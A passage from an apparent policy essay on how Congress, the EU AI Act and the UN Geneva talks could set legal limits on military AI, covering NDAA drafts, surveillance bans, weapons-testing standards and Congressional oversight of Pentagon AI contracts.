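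The older law exempts equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract, and that exemption might have covered an ordinary programming assistant. But the Pentagon's removal order of 5 March applied to all defence contracts, and a contractor that could lose a large contract has little reason to test the exemption. A supplier can therefore lose civilian sales because of a ban limited to military work, even though no court has allowed the government to forbid those sales.

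## Putting the limits into law

Anthropic's two limits applied only to Claude, so they stopped applying to the Pentagon's work when it changed suppliers. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration from June by the Pentagon's chief AI officer. According to the declaration, the government version of xAI's model, Grok, contributed to work on the Maven platform behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. Anthropic's contract could not restrict how officers used Grok, but an act of Congress could, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever model its staff used.

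### What a statute can and cannot do

A statute also binds suppliers that would otherwise accept any terms. A company that insists on a limit on surveillance then loses no business to its rivals, because the same limit applies to them. Only Congress can change the statute, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself and the parties to a classified contract can amend the contract in private.

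Congress has already banned the Pentagon from using certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's, through the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). An official can check compliance by looking at which software a unit has installed, but a ban on one use of a permitted model is much harder to check.

If Congress barred the Pentagon from tracking Americans with AI without court approval, an analyst on a classified network could still ask a model to match phone locations with home addresses. The supplier couldn't see the request, and the people being tracked wouldn't know about it. If one of them suspected it and sued the department, a judge would want proof that it had watched that person in particular. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law largely for lack of such proof in *Clapper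 v. Amnesty International USA* (2013).

A statute can require the department to keep records, give inspectors with security clearance the right to read them, and protect staff who report a breach. These measures may matter as much as prohibiting the analyst's request, because the prohibition alone doesn't make the request visible.

### The Senate bills

Several senators, most of them Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in 2026. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans and from deploying most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say over what an autonomous weapon does. It would also require detailed records of how the armed forces chose targets, protect whistleblowers and prohibit some uses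 of AI in mass surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*.

Elissa Slotkin's bill forbids three uses of AI outright, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons (Office of Senator Slotkin, *AI Guardrails Act*, 2026). It also sets the most measurable standard in any of the bills. Before fielding certain systems that use force, the Pentagon would have to show that they make errors no more often than trained human operators.

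This would take a good deal of testing. If operators misidentify 2% of targets, a system with the same error rate could still get through a short test without a mistake. The chance that it would get through 150 independent trials is

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

Testers would therefore need about 150 flawless trials to be reasonably confident that the system was at least as accurate as the operators, and another 150 to test it in snow or smoke. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and only 30% in snowfall. The standard also limits only the error rate, so mistakes would still increase with the number of targets.

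### What the Senate committee adopted

These proposals had a better chance in the NDAA than as separate bills, because Congress passes an NDAA every year. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the 2027 NDAA. The framework largely follows a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). It also includes much of a bill by Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his contribution as a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

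The draft turns the Pentagon's existing rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It also requires that operators be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control. The system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the department must log failures and near misses. Such records could help in a case like the Minab school strike, where Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

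The draft's only absolute rule forbids the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. The rest of the draft largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons, and the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

None of the bills fully defines meaningful human control, and Just Security notes that they do not specify how much time and information an operator needs. The Senate draft keeps the word "appropriate", so it would not close the directive's gap on rushed approvals.

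The House draft updated the Pentagon's policies but, unlike the Senate's, did not strengthen human oversight, according to *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* by ARI, an AI policy advocacy group. The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had drawn from the House and Senate versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, so Congress is asking for more autonomy as well as debating its limits.

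That bill still had to pass both chambers when the committee released it. Negotiators can drop or rewrite anything that only one chamber wanted, so the June draft shows only what the Senate committee supported. Its safeguards will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the final act.

### Protecting a supplier that refuses

By late July, next year's defence bill also contained an amendment to the law on supply chain risk designations. It would prohibit the government from designating a domestic company as a risk for declining contract terms. The amendment would not ban any military use of AI, but it would make it safer for companies to ask for limits in their contracts.

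The value of such legislation to a company like Anthropic would depend on the drafting. The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic. If Congress amended only the older one, the government could still use the other, the 2018 act, on which it won its appeal.

The department could also deny that the refusal played any part and cite another reason, such as the questions and hostile tone it held against Anthropic. A stronger clause would forbid a designation whenever the refusal was a substantial reason for it, and require some evidence that the company might sabotage its product.

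### What Congress can see

Congress can't easily write rules for contracts it hasn't read. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 23 March 2026 to ask about the AI contracts. In a second letter, on 6 July, Warren (2026) complained that the department had still disclosed only that the contracts allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. By her count, the Pentagon had by then announced agreements with eight companies. One of them, Reflection, had not yet released a model publicly.

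Warren requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower language that it had refused Anthropic. The answer would show how far the February dispute was about the limits themselves. Another of her questions was whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance", a gap left by the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's clause. Hegseth had until 20 July to reply to the letter.

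A single senator can ask such questions but can't compel an answer. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party controls the committees. Congress gets more information from reporting duties it has already written into law, and Basumallik and colleagues list three that cover autonomous weapons.

| Defence act | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Changes to Directive 3000.09, and the reasons | Briefing within 30 days |
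| 2025 | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| 2026 | Waivers of the directive, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Written notice within 30 days |

These duties cover only what the directive covers, so they miss most of what the AI contracts contain. The Pentagon has to tell Congress if it waives the review of an armed drone, but not if it deletes a surveillance limit from a supplier's terms. Congress could close this gap by requiring the Pentagon to send the defence committees every contract clause on permitted uses within 30 days of signing. Secrecy is a weak objection, because the committees already handle classified documents.

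The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but it defines these as systems with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool for 300 analysts might not qualify. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes another section of that year's legislation, which directs the intelligence agencies to develop model contract terms. If the agencies published these terms, legislators could at least ask where a particular contract departed from them.

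### The EU's military exclusion

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, excludes systems that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so a private contractor can benefit from it as well as an army. The purpose must be exclusive, so the Act still covers a general-purpose model on sale to everybody, even if an army is among the customers.

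The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to software that an army uses to search drone footage for faces on a watch list. But even brief civilian use brings a system under the Act, according to Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, quoted by Besliu (2026) in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. On that reading, the Act would apply if a city's police force borrowed the software for a weekend to identify people in recordings of a demonstration. Police work counts as civilian here, although it has some exemptions of its own.

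The Act classes identifying people from a distance as a high-risk use. Once its high-risk rules take effect, the police will have to make sure the software meets requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. That may be impossible if the training pictures are classified. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a digital rights group, argues that a check at this stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data and trained the model. Gambula replies that military systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards. Those standards may well make the software reliable for an army, but they were not written to protect demonstrators. The police could avoid the Act's requirements by leaving the search to a domestic intelligence service, if the search really was for national security.

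Products can also move from civilian to military use. For example, a company might sell software that ranks emergency calls so that ambulances reach the most urgent patients first. This is also a high-risk use, so the company has to document and test the product accordingly. If an army buys the software and adapts it to rank reports of enemy positions for attack, the company's duties for the ambulance version continue, but the Act doesn't cover the army's use, whether or not the army changes the software. The Act therefore doesn't require anyone to show that software tested on emergency calls can rank military targets. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, still applies to the attack, and national law may impose further requirements.

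The exclusion therefore leaves European suppliers without statutory backing for limits on military use. Supervision after development is also weak. Besliu finds that no single EU institution can track what happens to AI systems from projects the European Defence Fund has funded.

### The UN talks in Geneva

A treaty could bind rival armies at the same time, which would answer the complaint that a country loses by restricting itself. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries favour binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among those opposed.

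Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The meeting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Any one of them can therefore block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of another two years' delay.

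The convention's members have agreed to binding rules before. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies relied on them. Autonomous drones are much more useful, so the states that make them would give up more by banning them. The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997, but neither the United States nor Russia joined the landmine treaty.

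Compliance would also be difficult to check, because a software setting can be the only difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't. The talks concern weapons, so an agreement might not cover a language model that draws up a target list for an officer, and it would not cover domestic surveillance.

### Who should draw the lines

The Pentagon's best argument against suppliers' limits is that elected authorities should decide how the country fights. This argument supports letting Congress decide at least as well as it supports leaving the decision to the defense secretary, because the Constitution gives Congress power to make rules for the armed forces. The argument is also consistent with Tillipman's objection to making such rules through individual contracts. ARI (2026) asked Congress in June to guarantee that members of the armed forces have the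 final decision over lethal autonomous weapons.

Congress is slow, though. The Pentagon's framework for assessing AI models under the 2026 act isn't due until June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems aren't required until January 2028. Developers will have released and replaced several generations of models by then. A badly worded ban could also prohibit defensive systems that have to shoot down a missile before anyone can approve the shot.

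The armed forces understand these details better than legislators do, and they can change a policy in weeks. But the Pentagon writes its directive, interprets it and decides when to waive it. The Senate draft would have the department's operational testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

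Suppliers are often the first to learn where their models fail, and they can act before Congress does. But they have no comparable claim to decide which lawful operations a country should conduct.

The case for a statute is strongest for domestic surveillance. It concerns citizens' rights, and decisions about it rarely have to be made in the middle of a battle. The main question is when the government may link purchased records to a named American, and that question will not change with every new model. Autonomous weapons are harder to legislate for because their accuracy depends on the target, the weather and the software version. Congress could require tests, records and a human who can intervene, and let the armed forces set the error limits for each weapon. Congress would also need the suppliers' test results, since a model's developer may know about a weakness that the Pentagon did not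 find in its own tests.
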